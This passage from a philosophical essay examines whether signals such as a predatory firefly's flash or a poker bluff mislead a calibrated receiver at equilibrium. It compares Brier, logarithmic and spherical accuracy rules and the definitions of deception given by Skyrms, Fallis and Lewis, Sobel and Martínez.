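before: (3/7)² + (6/7)² + (3/7)² = 54/49 ≈ 1.102

after: (3/4)² + (3/4)² + 0² = 18/16 = 1.125

The predator's part of the Brier penalty falls by about 0.17 because her probability has risen. The part from the two false states rises by about 0.20, because each had a probability of 3/7 before the flash and now one of them has 3/4. Squaring the errors penalizes one large error more than two smaller ones with the same total.

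This is not a freak result. If there are r mates for every predator and all of them flash, some algebra shows that a predator's flash raises the Brier penalty whenever some patches are empty but their share is below

r(r − 1) ÷ (r² + r + 1)

If mates and predators are equally common, the Brier penalty never rises. With two mates per predator, it rises if fewer than 2/7 of the patches are empty. That limit is 6/13 with three mates per predator and about 81% with ten. The rarer predators are compared with mates, the more often the two rules disagree. So Fallis and Lewis can conclude that no adjusted male is misled only if the Brier rule is wrong about cases like this one.

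They had in fact argued in 2016 that it is. They develop the argument further in Lewis and Fallis's *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (2021), with an example that happens to have the same numbers. A detective gives Tom a probability of 1/7 of being the murderer, and Dick and Harry 3/7 each. Tom did it. She then finds evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two, so her probabilities become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. She has plainly made progress, yet her Brier penalty has gone up. Lewis and Fallis propose a requirement that they call Elimination: if someone rules out a false hypothesis and keeps the ratios among the rest, an acceptable measure must count her as more accurate. (They later add an exception for someone who gives the truth no chance at all.)

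Their main support for this requirement comes from science, where much of the work is ruling out hypotheses. Suppose a true hypothesis starts out one third as probable as each of ten false rivals, and experiments eliminate the rivals one by one. The scientist's Brier penalty starts at 1.03. It rises to 1.08 when three rivals are left, 1.10 when two are left and 1.125 when one is left, then drops to zero when the last is eliminated. If she never eliminates the last rival, every successful experiment will have made her less accurate.

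*Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) finds the same pattern in real experiments. In 1887, physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. The Michelson–Morley experiment ruled out a stationary ether, but it could not distinguish an ether that the Earth drags along from the truth, that there is no ether. For a scientist who gave "no ether" a probability of 4% and the other two hypotheses 48% each, the result raised the Brier penalty from 1.38 to 1.69.

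Defenders of the Brier rule can say that such a scientist was right to update on the evidence, since that gave her the best expected accuracy, but was unlucky that her actual accuracy went down. Five heads in a row from a fair coin, for example, will mislead anyone who suspected a bias towards heads. But Lewis and Fallis point out that the five heads favour a false hypothesis over the true one, whereas the detective's evidence favours neither Tom nor Dick. It is hard to see how evidence could mislead if it correctly clears Harry and is neutral about everything else.

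Jeffrey Dunn gives a better defence. According to Lewis and Fallis, he thinks the detective is less accurate because she has put most of her probability on one false suspect. They accept that this can be bad in itself, and that she would be worse off if her probabilities had gone to 1/7, 6/7 and 0. But they deny that it can outweigh an increase in the probability of the truth when the probability of the remaining falsehood has grown by the same factor. The *spherical rule*, which divides the probability of the true state by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities, shows that a measure can be consistent with both points. It penalizes concentrating probability on one false state, but still counts the detective, and the male firefly, as more accurate than before.

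Dunn also argues in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others, so ruling out one that is close can be a loss. This is harder to apply to fireflies. A male who expects a mate is at least right that there is a firefly in the patch, while one who expects nothing is wrong about that but stays away from the predatory female.

The debate about the Brier rule continues. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls the conclusions that Fallis and Lewis draw from such cases "somewhat hasty". Lewis and Fallis show that the logarithmic and spherical rules can also violate Elimination when extended in the obvious way to score compound statements such as "Tom or Dick did it". Lewis and colleagues leave open the possibility that the Brier rule does measure accuracy, and that making progress involves more than becoming more accurate.

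Even so, the Brier rule is a poor basis for calling the firefly a deceiver. With three mates for every predator, her flash would count as misleading an adjusted male if 40% of the forest's patches were empty but not if 50% were, although she would send the same flash and he would respond the same way in both cases. The rule also brings back the problem with the cups. If the ball is under the first cup and you had a hunch that it was under one of the other two, turning over an empty third cup can raise your Brier penalty, though nobody would say the cup had misled you.

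## Testing a single signal rather than the average

The forecaster's dry day showed that a signal can mislead a receiver whose expectations are right on average, though the forecaster wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Poker players bluff in order to mislead their opponents, and bluffs work even on opponents who expect them.

### A bluff in full

Two players each put half a chip into the pot, which then holds 1. The sender draws a hand that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only she sees it. A strong hand beats the receiver's and a weak one loses to it. She can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or she can bet 1. If she bets, the receiver can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1 himself, and then the better hand takes everything. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, solve this game for any size of pot and bet. With these sizes, the sender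 bets all her strong hands and half her weak ones, and the receiver calls half of her bets. In 80 typical deals, this happens:

| Sender's hand | Checks | Bets, and he folds | Bets, and he calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (40 deals) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Weak (40 deals) | 20 | 10 | 10 |

This is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, counting winnings from the moment the pot is on the table. Twenty of the sixty bets come from weak hands, so an adjusted receiver who sees a bet gives a weak hand a probability of 1/3. If he calls, he wins 2 one time in three and loses 1 two times in three, which averages zero. Folding also gives him zero, so he can't do better than calling half the time. With a weak hand, the sender gets zero by checking. A bluff wins her 1 if he folds and loses her 1 if he calls, which also averages zero. With a strong hand, she averages 1.5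 by betting and would get 1 by checking.

The sender averages 1.5 on strong hands and zero on weak ones, for an average of 0.75 a deal. If she never bluffed, every bet would come from a strong hand, so an adjusted receiver would always fold and she would average 0.5 a deal.

In a single bluff, her hand is weak. The receiver gave this a probability of 1/2 before the bet and gives it 1/3 afterward. There are only two states, so he is now farther from the truth by every measure of accuracy. Yet he is calibrated, he is responding as well as he can, and he knows that one bet in three is a bluff. On average, the accuracy he gains when she checks weak hands more than makes up for this loss, as the averaging result requires, but he still folds the winning hand in ten deals.

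The shift in his probabilities also explains why he sometimes folds, since most bets come from strong hands. If a bet had left his probability of facing a strong hand at 1/2, calling would have won him 0.5 on average and he would have called every time.

So the objection fails as a general claim about adjusted receivers, unless its defenders deny that a bluff like this one deceives. It may still be right about the firefly, because the predator's flash makes the truth more probable if every predator flashes, whereas the bluffer's bet makes it less probable.

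How far a bluff misleads the receiver depends on how common strong hands are. As long as they make up less than two thirds of all hands, the sender bluffs just often enough to keep the receiver indifferent between calling and folding. With this pot and bet, the receiver is indifferent when a bet leaves a 1/3 probability that the sender's hand is weak. If one hand in ten is strong, the sender bluffs with only one weak hand in eighteen, and each bluff lowers the receiver's probability that the hand is weak from 9/10 to 1/3.

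If more than two thirds of hands are strong, she bets every hand and he always folds. Suppose four hands in five are strong. He then learns nothing from a bet, and his probability for a weak hand stays at 1/5. Her bluffs no longer mislead him by the test of accuracy, although they now succeed every time. The same is true of the high-cost firm that keeps out a competitor by charging a low-cost firm's price. This result is awkward for anyone who defines deception by a loss of accuracy.

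### Courting males

Animals can play almost the same game. In the mating example from Shea and colleagues, a quarter of males are high-quality. A male gets a payoff of 2 if the female accepts him and 1 if she refuses. She gets 2 for accepting a high-quality male, 0 for accepting a low-quality one, and 1 for refusing. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2.

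At the equilibrium they describe, all the high-quality males and a third of the low-quality ones display, and females accept half of the males that display. A low-quality male who displays therefore lowers the probability of the truth, that he is low-quality, from 3/4 to 1/2. Like the bluffer, he gains nothing on average by displaying. He gets 1.5 from the females' mixed response but loses 1/2 by displaying, which leaves him with the 1 he would have had otherwise. Shea and colleagues call this deception only if the female accepts him, and attempted deception if she refuses.

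### Does the misleading do any work?

Fallis and Lewis use Skyrms's three-state game to give an example of deception at equilibrium. In their System 1.2, terrestrial females send signal 1 seven times in nine and signal 2 otherwise, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females send signal 3. After signal 1, an adjusted male assigns a probability of 7/9 to the female being terrestrial and 2/9 to her being amphibious. So when an amphibious female sends signal 1, the probability he assigns to the truth falls from 1/3 to 2/9.

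With three states, it takes an argument to show that he is less accurate overall, because signal 1 also correctly rules out an aquatic female. Fallis and Lewis compare three sets of probabilities, in the order terrestrial, amphibious, aquatic:

- Before the signal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3
- An intermediate case: 2/3, 1/3, 0
- After the signal: 7/9, 2/9, 0

The intermediate case is no more accurate than the starting point, because the truth has the same probability in both and the intermediate case puts all the remaining probability on one false state. The final case is less accurate than the intermediate one, because it moves probability from the true state to a false one. So the male ends up less accurate than he started, on any measure that formal epistemologists have proposed.

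But he does the same thing after signal 1 as after signal 2. He gets 8 from the beach either way, and his best alternative would average about 7.8. Every female gets 10, as she would in System 1.1, where terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and mislead nobody. It is therefore unclear what an amphibious female gains by misleading him.

Some swapping does help the females. If amphibious females never sent signal 1, it would identify terrestrial females, and the male would take them to dry land, where they get 2 instead of 10. He stays on the beach only if amphibious females send at least a fifth of all signal 1s. But they could just as well send half, and then signal 1 would only rule out aquatic females, as in System 1.1. The females benefit because the signal is ambiguous, and misleading the male is a by-product.

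Fallis and Lewis consider the worry that the misleading in System 1.2 is an accident. They reply that many of the game's equilibria involve misleading signals, and that the females average 10 with this strategy but only 4.7 if they always reveal what they are. Both points are correct, but neither gives the females a reason to prefer System 1.2 to System 1.1. Fallis and Lewis also concede that the misleading signal would become neither more nor less common under the replicator dynamics. A population could drift into and out of misleading its males without changing anyone's payoff.

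System 1.2 does show that signals can mislead a calibrated receiver at equilibrium. But it is a weaker example of deception than the bluff, because a signal that merely ruled out aquatic females would have served the amphibious female equally well, whereas the bluffer would have lost her bet if it had not changed the receiver's probabilities.

### What the sender has to gain

This matters because, for Fallis and Lewis as for Skyrms, the benefit to the sender stands in for intention and is what makes the misleading no accident. (The benefit may go to the sender's relatives, who share her genes.)

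Skyrms measures the sender's benefit against the payoff the sender would get if the receiver knew the true state. Fallis and Lewis give two examples to show that this is the wrong comparison.

In System 2.1, half the females are terrestrial and half are amphibious. An amphibious female gets 12 on the beach, 4 on dry land and nothing in the water. Three times in eight, she sends a signal that terrestrial females send twice as often. This lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 1/2 to 1/3, and the male takes her to dry land. If he had known she was amphibious, he would have taken her to the water. She gets 4 instead of nothing, so by Skyrms's standard she has benefited. But she also has a signal that both kinds of female send equally often, and if she had sent it, he would have taken her to the beach, where she gets 12. Her average payoff over all her signals is 4.5, which is more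 than the 4 she gets from the misleading one, so selection would make that signal rarer, and sending it at all may well be a mistake.

The other example goes wrong in the opposite direction. In System 3.2, females have only two signals. Terrestrial females send signal 1 and aquatic females send signal 2. Amphibious females used to send signal 2 as well, and the male took them to the beach, where their payoff was 2. Now two in seven send signal 1. The male takes them to dry land, where their payoff is 5, and the probability of the truth falls from 1/3 to 2/9. Selection favours this signal, and the male gets nothing from the mating. Yet by Skyrms's standard the female hasn't benefited, because she would have got 10 if he had known the truth and taken her to the water.

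An obvious alternative is to compare the misleading signal with the best of the sender's other signals. Putting the cases side by side shows that this doesn't work either:

| Misleading signal | Sender's average payoff | If the receiver knew the truth | From her best other signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet with a weak hand | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Display by a low-quality male | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Signal 1 from an amphibious female, System 1.2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
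| The same, System 2.1 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| The same, System 3.2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

Only System 3.2 shows a gain over the sender's other signals. The bluff and the display show none, because a sender who mixes signals at equilibrium gets the same expected payoff from each. If bluffing had a higher payoff than checking, she would bluff more often, and the receiver would call more often until the advantage disappeared. The first low-quality male to display, when females still accepted every male that displayed, would have got a payoff of 1.5 instead of 1. That gain explains why the display spread, but it disappears by the time the population reaches equilibrium.

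Comparing whole strategies shows the bluffer's gain only if the receiver's response can change too. Against a receiver who keeps calling half the time, a sender who never bluffs also averages 0.75. Her average drops to 0.5 because he would learn to stop calling. Bluffing therefore benefits her by getting her strong hands called, and the receiver's losses also come from those hands. When she is weak, he averages 1 whether she checks, which gives him the pot, or bluffs, which gives him an even chance of winning 2. When she is strong, he loses 0.5 on average, and he would lose nothing if he could safely fold.

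Fallis and Lewis also compare whole strategies, and they don't settle on one formula. In each case they ask whether something keeps the misleading signal in use, such as an equilibrium it belongs to or selection that is making it more common. They also drop Skyrms's requirement that the receiver lose by the signal. That requirement would exclude white lies told for the hearer's own good, and the receiver's loss doesn't help explain why the sender keeps misleading him.

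In System 3.2, selection will continue until every amphibious female sends signal 1. Once more than half of them do, the signal raises the probability of the truth, that the sender is amphibious, above 1/3. Once all of them do, it only rules out an aquatic female. The male still takes them to dry land, though the water would by then be equally good for him, and they still get 5. So by the test of accuracy, a signal that misled receivers when few of these senders misused it stops misleading them when all of them do. The same is true of the predatory firefly's flash.

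### Comparing a signal with the alternatives

Sobel avoids part of this difficulty by comparing a message with the sender's other messages. On his definition, a message m is deceptive in state s if there is another message n, after which the receiver would have given s some probability, such that

beliefs after m = p × (beliefs after n) + (1 − p) × (beliefs that rule out s)

for some p less than 1. So m is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with the beliefs he would have had after n, diluted with error.

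For the bluff, n is a check, which would make the receiver certain that the hand was weak. A bet gives him a mixture of one third of that belief and two thirds of the belief that the hand is strong, so p is 1/3 and the bluff is deceptive. Sobel's own example has the same structure. The sender always sends B in one state and randomizes between A and B in the other, and sending B in the second state is deceptive. The receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, and some payoffs make this an equilibrium.

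His test also covers bluffs that succeed every time. When four hands in five are strong, a bet leaves the receiver's probabilities unchanged. But betting a weak hand is deceptive if the receiver would have taken a check as a sign of weakness, because checking would have brought him closer to the truth.

Sobel's test, however, doesn't count the firefly's flash as deceptive. If every predator flashes, darkness rules out a predator, so the test doesn't allow darkness as the alternative message. Similarly, the test doesn't count the amphibious female's signal in System 1.1 as deceptive, because the only other signal in use would have made the male certain that she was aquatic.

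Sobel's test can even be more lenient than one based on loss of accuracy. When only a quarter of predators flash, a predator is less likely after a flash and more likely after darkness. But a flash also rules out an empty patch, which would have a probability of 4/5 after darkness. The male's beliefs after a flash are not a diluted version of his beliefs after darkness, so the flash isn't deceptive by Sobel's test, even though it is misleading by the logarithmic rule.

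In other cases, Sobel's test is much stricter. A man who says his boat dates from 2015 or 2016 deceives by this definition if the buyer would have believed him had he said 2015. Sobel accepts this, and counts partial disclosure as deceptive whenever full disclosure was possible, even though it improves the receiver's beliefs. Anyone who thinks withholding information is not deception will find the definition too broad here.

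Sobel gives two reasons for not using the prior as the baseline, which are good in general but hardly apply to adjusted receivers. The first is that a message could count as deceptive without influencing the receiver, if he would have held the same inaccurate beliefs whatever he heard. But a calibrated receiver whose beliefs don't depend on the message keeps his prior. The second is that a sender could be unable to avoid deceiving, if every message she had would make the receiver less accurate. But by the averaging result, at least one of the signals that senders use in any given state leaves the probability of that state no lower than it was. So the prior is still a workable baseline for the receivers in this debate, and using it doesn't make vague signals count as deceptive.

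### Judging the whole code

Martínez raises a different objection, that judging signals one at a time is a mistake. He sees the sender and receiver as jointly building a code, or channel, that connects states to acts. Both care about which acts follow which states, and "individual signals are just means to an end."

To compare codes, he rescales each player's payoffs as losses, so that the highest payoff in the game is a loss of 0 and the lowest is a loss of 1. In Skyrms's three-state game, System 1.1 gives the females an average loss of 0 and the males one of 0.133. In another equilibrium, terrestrial females send one signal and all other females send a second one. The male responds with dry land and water respectively, so he loses nothing and the females lose 0.533. The best available compromises lie on the straight line between these two results. At its midpoint, the females lose 0.267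 and the males 0.067, so that each side is halfway between its better equilibrium and its worse one. A preprint of Martínez's paper gives a code that achieves this, as the probability of each act in each state:

| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Amphibious | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Aquatic | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A simple way to produce these results is to have one signal for each act. The beach signal then comes from a terrestrial female with probability 0.7 and from an amphibious one with probability 0.3. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 0.3, and she gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got had the male known her type. Martínez confirms that the signal is misleading under the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules. So a signal from a perfectly balanced code meets the usual conditions for deception.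 Martínez finds it awkward to say that the female is manipulating the male. He argues that if she is, the male must be manipulating her to the same extent, since the male can grant or refuse the acts she wants.

This argument supports the original objection less than it might seem to. Martínez says he doesn't contest Skyrms's definition of deception, and he agrees that misleading plus benefit captures an important part of the idea. He disputes describing such signals as manipulation or exploitation. One can accept all of that and still hold that the amphibious female deceives the male.

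The balanced code is also not an equilibrium. Terrestrial and amphibious females both get 10 on the beach and only 2 from the other act the code assigns them, so each would do better by always sending the beach signal. If they all did, the result would be System 1.1. Martínez acknowledges that no equilibrium reaches any of the fairer compromises, and the blog post *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* also points out that these compromises are unstable. Engineers could design such a code for two users, but selection on these females would not preserve it.

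A defender of the single-signal test can add that it already takes the whole code into account, because the probability of a state after a signal depends on how often senders use that signal in every state. A commenter on the blog post makes the related point that deceptive signals stand out against the other signals in the same code. Most senders use the code in ways that help receivers who rely on it, and deceivers depend on them.

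Fairness doesn't require anyone to be misled in Martínez's example either. Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females each send their own signal half the time and a shared signal the other half, while aquatic females always send a fourth signal. The male takes females that send the shared signal to the beach and otherwise does what suits him best. The females average 7.33 and the males 9.33, as in the balanced code. The shared signal only rules out an aquatic female, and each of the other signals identifies the kind of female that sent it. The balanced code misleads because of the particular way Martínez divided the beach trips between terrestrial and amphibious females.

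Even where misleading is unavoidable, a fair practice can contain deceptive acts. If two poker players swap seats after every deal, each averages half the pot and bluffs as often as the other, so neither exploits the other over an evening. But every bluff lowers the probability the opponent assigns to the truth from 1/2 to 1/3, and half of the bluffs make him fold the better hand.

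## Choosing the question the receiver is misled about

A bet in poker bears on a single question, whether the sender's hand is strong or weak, so it is clear what a bluff misleads the receiver about. A firefly's flash bears on several questions. When a predator sends it, an adjusted male's probability for the truth rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and both the logarithmic and the Brier rule count that as a gain. But a reader commenting on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* points out that the flash moves him the right way about predators and empty patches, and the wrong way about mates. Suppose we put the three possibilities to him as separate yes-or-no questions:

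| Question | True answer | Its probability before the flash | After the flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a predator here? | Yes | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Is the patch empty? | No | 1/2 | 1 |
| Is there a mate here? | No | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each question has only two answers, so when the probability of the true one falls, the male's belief becomes less accurate by every measure. The flash therefore misleads him about whether there is a mate, although it makes him more accurate about which of the three states holds. Both can happen because "no mate" covers two states, a predator and an empty patch. The flash doubles the probability of a predator, but that increase is smaller than the loss from ruling out an empty patch, which accounted for three quarters of the probability of "no mate".

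Under the logarithmic rule, the gains and losses from successive questions add up, so a gain on one question can offset a loss on another. The commenter gives no figures for this. The flash brings the male one bit closer to the truth overall, whichever question he asks first. If he first asks whether there is a firefly in the patch, he gains one bit on that question and nothing on which kind it is. If he first asks whether there is a mate, he loses one bit on that question, then gains two on whether a patch without a mate holds a predator or nothing, since the probability of a predator in such a patch rises from 1/4 to 1.

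The Brier rule adds up the squared errors on the three questions in the table, with equal weight on each. If the question about mates counted more than one and a half times as much as each of the others, the male's penalty would rise. In *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, Dunn recommends weighted rules of accuracy, but he wants the weights to reflect how close a false hypothesis is to the truth, not how much the hypothesis matters to a firefly.

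### The evil liar and the hostile witness

Another commenter on the same post imagines meeting a stranger and deciding whether to be friends. Good people, who always tell the truth, make up 49% of strangers. Another 49% are evil but just as truthful, and the remaining 2% are evil and lie. You ask this one whether he is good, and he says yes. Out of a hundred strangers, 51 would say that, of whom 49 are good and two are evil liars. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities, which the comment doesn't work out:

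| | Before the answer | After "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 96% |
| Evil and truthful | 49% | 0% |
| Evil liar | 2% | 4% |
| Evil of either kind | 51% | 4% |

If the stranger is an evil liar, his answer has nearly doubled the probability of the truth. It ruled out a false state without changing the odds between the other two, so you are more accurate by Lewis and Fallis's Elimination requirement. But you are also almost certain that he is good. The commenter concludes that the lie worked as intended, and that nothing about it was "priced into the equilibrium".

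Other readers replied that evil people who act strategically would all lie. Everyone would then say yes, so your probability for "evil" would stay at 51% and the answer would mislead nobody by the test of accuracy. The commenter answered that some evil people may be willing to kick puppies but not to lie. Another reply was that the example assumes a definition of lying, which is what the post calls into question. This objection doesn't affect the numbers, because we can describe the 2% as evil people who answer yes.

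The example depends on the evil people who tell the truth, because they make a "yes" good evidence. The firefly case doesn't need honest predators, because empty patches stay dark. A flash is therefore evidence of a mate even if every predator flashes.

In the other example, a seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west of him. He does best by going towards it and worst by going directly away from it, with the other two directions in between. He meets a witness who knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses want to help him and one third want to hinder him, and he knows these proportions. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness tells him it is in the south.

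Helpful witnesses say "south" when the object is in the south, and hostile ones say it when the object is in the north. So the seeker gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3. If the object is in the north, the probability he gives to the truth has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, but he walks south, directly away from the object.

This is a clearer case of misleading than the firefly's. The seeker gains one bit by learning that the object is on the north–south line. But the odds between north and south were even and are now two to one against the truth, so he loses about 0.58 bits. The predator's flash doesn't change the odds between a predator and a mate. The seeker is less accurate under the Brier and spherical rules, even with all four directions kept separate. He is more accurate only under the logarithmic rule, which depends only on the true state's probability.

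Sobel's test also separates the two cases, classing the witness's message as deceptive but not the firefly's flash. If the witness had said "north", the seeker would have given north a probability of 2/3. The message is deceptive because his actual beliefs are an even mixture of the beliefs he would have had then and certainty that the object is in the south. The example is therefore good evidence against judging a signal only by the probability of the true state. It is weaker evidence that the adjusted firefly is misled, because we can call the witness's message deceptive without dropping any of the distinctions in the model.

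### Dividing the states by sender

If merging states can make a signal misleading, splitting them can have the opposite effect. In System 1.2, terrestrial and amphibious females usually send different signals but swap them two times in nine. Fallis and Lewis count the swapped signal as deceptive. They also say that the mixture could arise in two ways: each female might swap some of the time, or a fixed share of the females might always send the other kind's signal. On the second reading, we can treat the swappers as separate kinds of female, which Fallis and Lewis do not do:

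| Kind of female | Before the signal | After signal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial, usual signal | 7/27 | 7/9 |
| Terrestrial, swapped signal | 2/27 | 0 |
| Amphibious, usual signal | 7/27 | 0 |
| Amphibious, swapped signal | 2/27 | 2/9 |
| Aquatic | 9/27 | 0 |

When an amphibious swapper sends signal 1, the signal triples the probabilities of her own kind and one false kind, and rules out the rest. The empty cup example has the same pattern. The Brier penalty still rises, from 1.11 to 1.21, but Fallis and Lewis reject the Brier rule because it gives that result in such cases. So by their own standard, their example of deception at equilibrium stops being misleading once the model has five states, even though the male gets the same signals just as often, takes the same females to the beach and has the same payoffs as before.

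The same trick works on any signal to a calibrated receiver. If each state specifies which signal the sender will use, she always sends that signal in that state, so sending it cannot lower the state's probability. In the poker game, the probability of "a weak hand that she will bet" rises from 1/4 to 1/3 when she bluffs. Nobody would accept this as evidence that the bluff didn't mislead her opponent. If the finest division of states were always the right one, then by the logarithmic rule no signal would ever mislead a calibrated receiver.

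Allowing every possible question is no better. When you turn over the empty third cup and the ball is under the second, the probability of "no", the true answer to "is it under the first cup?", falls from 2/3 to 1/2. In general, a signal that raises the probability of any false state misleads the receiver about whether that state holds. Allowing every question therefore brings back the half of Skyrms's test that Fallis and Lewis rejected. If the firefly's flash is misleading and turning over the empty cup is not, we need a reason to prefer some questions to others.

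### Using the receiver's payoffs

One reasonable rule is to separate two states only if the difference between them affects the receiver's payoffs. An amphibious female who swaps signals gives the male the same payoff as any other amphibious female, so the rule merges them again and the signal is misleading after all. The rule does the same for the two kinds of weak hand in poker. But it keeps the firefly's three states separate, as long as flying to a predator and flying to an empty patch have different payoffs for the male.

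A stricter rule would group states by the receiver's best act, but it would discard distinctions that can matter. Under this rule, a male firefly faces only two states, "mate" and "no mate", because he should approach a mate and stay away otherwise, and the predator's flash misleads him. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* observes that the male in Skyrms's three-state game doesn't need to tell amphibious females from aquatic ones if he can recognise the terrestrial ones, because water is best for both other types. But the distinction matters when he isn't sure whether a female is terrestrial. The beach is a good compromise if she could be terrestrial or amphibious, but useless if she could be terrestrial or aquatic.

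Martínez remarks that existing tests of whether a signal misleads depend only on the probabilities of states and signals, not on payoffs. He thinks being misled about payoffs matters more to a receiver than being misled about probabilities, but he leaves the connection between the two for another paper.

One way to connect them is to score the receiver's beliefs by the payoff he gets from acting on them. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), following an observation by Frongillo and Kash, explains that any decision problem yields a proper measure of accuracy in this way, and that any proper measure is the payoff from best responses in some decision problem. So a calibrated receiver can't lose on average by this score either, though he can on a particular occasion.

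Suppose a male firefly gains 10 from a mating, loses 6 by flying to an empty patch, and loses 5 on average by flying to a predator, because most males escape. Before any flash, flying to a patch would bring him −0.5 on average, so he stays away and gets 0. After a flash, it would bring him 5 on average, so he goes. If the sender is a predator, the flash lowers the male's average score from 0 to −5.

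However, this score does not distinguish being misled from doing badly. When an amphibious female in System 1.2 sends her usual signal, the male's probability for the truth rises from 1/3 to 7/9, and he considers both false states less likely. But he now takes her to the beach and gets 8, whereas without a signal he would have chosen the water and got 10. Better information has therefore lowered his payoff by 2. Sobel calls a message *damaging* if another message would have led the receiver to a better payoff, and *deceptive* only if it worsens his beliefs.

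A better way to develop Martínez's remark is to ask whether the signal improves the receiver's estimate of what each act would bring him. The commenter who raised the question of mates suggests something similar, that the flash moves the male's estimate of expected utility in the wrong direction. With the payoffs above, his estimate for approaching goes from −0.5 to 5 when the true figure is −5. For the mating game, these are the male's estimates when the female is amphibious:

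| Act | Before any signal | Signal 1, System 1.1 | Signal 1, System 1.2 | Signal 2, System 1.2 | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry land | 3.3 | 5 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Water | 6.7 | 5 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 10 |
| Beach | 5.3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Signal 2, the honest one, brings all three estimates closer to the truth, even though it leads him to a worse act. The swapped signal 1 in System 1.2 makes two of the estimates much less accurate. Splitting females by the signal they send wouldn't change any of these figures, so this test doesn't depend on how finely the model divides the states.

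But signal 1 in System 1.1 also makes two of the estimates worse, even though it only rules out an aquatic female. Before the signal, the male rated the water highly partly because she might have been aquatic. She wasn't, but the water would have suited her anyway. Likewise, the adjusted firefly rightly doubted before the flash that there was a mate in the patch, but mainly because he thought the patch might be empty. A defender of the objection can fairly say that, as far as his beliefs go, the flash only corrects a mistake that happened to support a true conclusion, but the predator eats because the firefly gives up that conclusion.

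### What the sender's gain depends on

This suggests asking which change in the receiver's probabilities benefits the sender. The commenter argues that the rise in the probability of a mate explains the predator's choice of signal, since she uses the signal that mates use, it brings in as many males as possible, and males avoid places where they think a predator is too likely. The commenter adds that any other signal would have informed the male better, but that is true only if predators in general used that other signal.

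Approaching has an average payoff of 5 because the flash doubles the probability of a mate. If the flash had ruled out an empty patch but moved all of that probability to "predator", the probability of a mate would be 1/3 and that of a predator 2/3. With the same payoffs, approaching would then have an average payoff of zero, and the male would have no reason to go. The predator gets her meal because the male has become less accurate about mates, even though he has become more accurate about predators.

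Fallis and Lewis should find this hard to dismiss, because they require the sender's benefit to explain why it is no accident that the receiver is misled. To give that explanation, they have to identify which change in the receiver's probabilities brings the benefit. For the bluff, it is the fall in the probability of a weak hand, and for the firefly, it is the rise in the probability of a mate. In System 1.2 there is no such change, because the male goes to the beach whichever of the two signals an amphibious female sends.

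### Is the choice of question arbitrary?

A defender of the objection can reply that this chooses the question after the fact. Almost any signal that leaves more than one possibility open will mislead somebody about something. A critic who knows that the male died can always find a question he got wrong. It would be fairer to judge his beliefs about all the states together, because that treats every question alike.

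Judging all the states together isn't neutral, because someone has to decide what the states are, and the five-state version of System 1.2 shows how much can depend on that. Someone also has to choose the measure of accuracy. The philosopher Levinstein describes a way to rate someone's probabilities by averaging over the good and bad decisions they might lead to. A theorem of Schervish's shows that, under some natural assumptions, this yields the sort of accuracy measures that epistemologists accept. So we can read the logarithmic or the Brier rule as a view about which decisions a receiver is likely to face. A broad average makes sense for someone who may use the information in many ways, but less sense for a male firefly, who uses the flash to decide whether to approach.

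The charge of choosing the question after the fact also fails if the receiver's interests settle the question before anyone sends a signal. The male was looking for a mate before the flash. We don't need to know his exact payoffs. Sobel suggests starting from a set of preferences the receiver might have, and counting a belief as farther from the truth if acting on it would leave such a receiver worse off. Sobel compares messages with each other, but we can also use the male's beliefs before the flash as the baseline.

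Take any male who gains *a* from a mate, loses *b* on average by approaching a predator, and loses *c* (possibly zero) by flying to an empty patch. The value of approaching is then

before the flash: a/3 − b/6 − c/2

after the flash: 2a/3 − b/3

The second figure is twice the first plus *c*. So the flash never puts off a male who would have gone anyway, and it attracts some who would have stayed away. When a predator sends the flash, it harms those males and helps none, whatever the sizes of *a*, *b* and *c*. For an entomologist collecting *Photuris* females, the same flash from a predator can only help, because it raises the probability that the sender is the animal he wants. The verdict differs between the two receivers because their interests differ, and each had those interests before the flash.

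This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it implies that a plain truth can mislead. Suppose you can buy a ticket for 40 pence that pays a pound if the ball is under the first cup. You would decline at a probability of 1/3, but buy after seeing that the third cup is empty. If the ball is under the second cup, seeing the empty cup has misled you about the ticket. That seems tolerable, since we call evidence misleading even when nobody is deceiving anyone. The requirement that a sender benefit systematically also keeps bad luck from counting as deception.

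The seller who truthfully says that his 2015 boat dates from 2015 or 2016 is a harder case, because he does benefit. Suppose buyers pay according to the boat's expected age. A buyer who thought every year from 2010 to 2016 equally likely would have guessed 2013 on average and now guesses 2015.5, which is closer. But a buyer who had already narrowed it down to 2014, 2015 or 2016, all equally likely, would have correctly guessed 2015, and the same statement moves that guess half a year off. The test used for fireflies therefore implies that the seller misled the second buyer about the boat's age but not the first.

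## Comparing the signal with what it usually means

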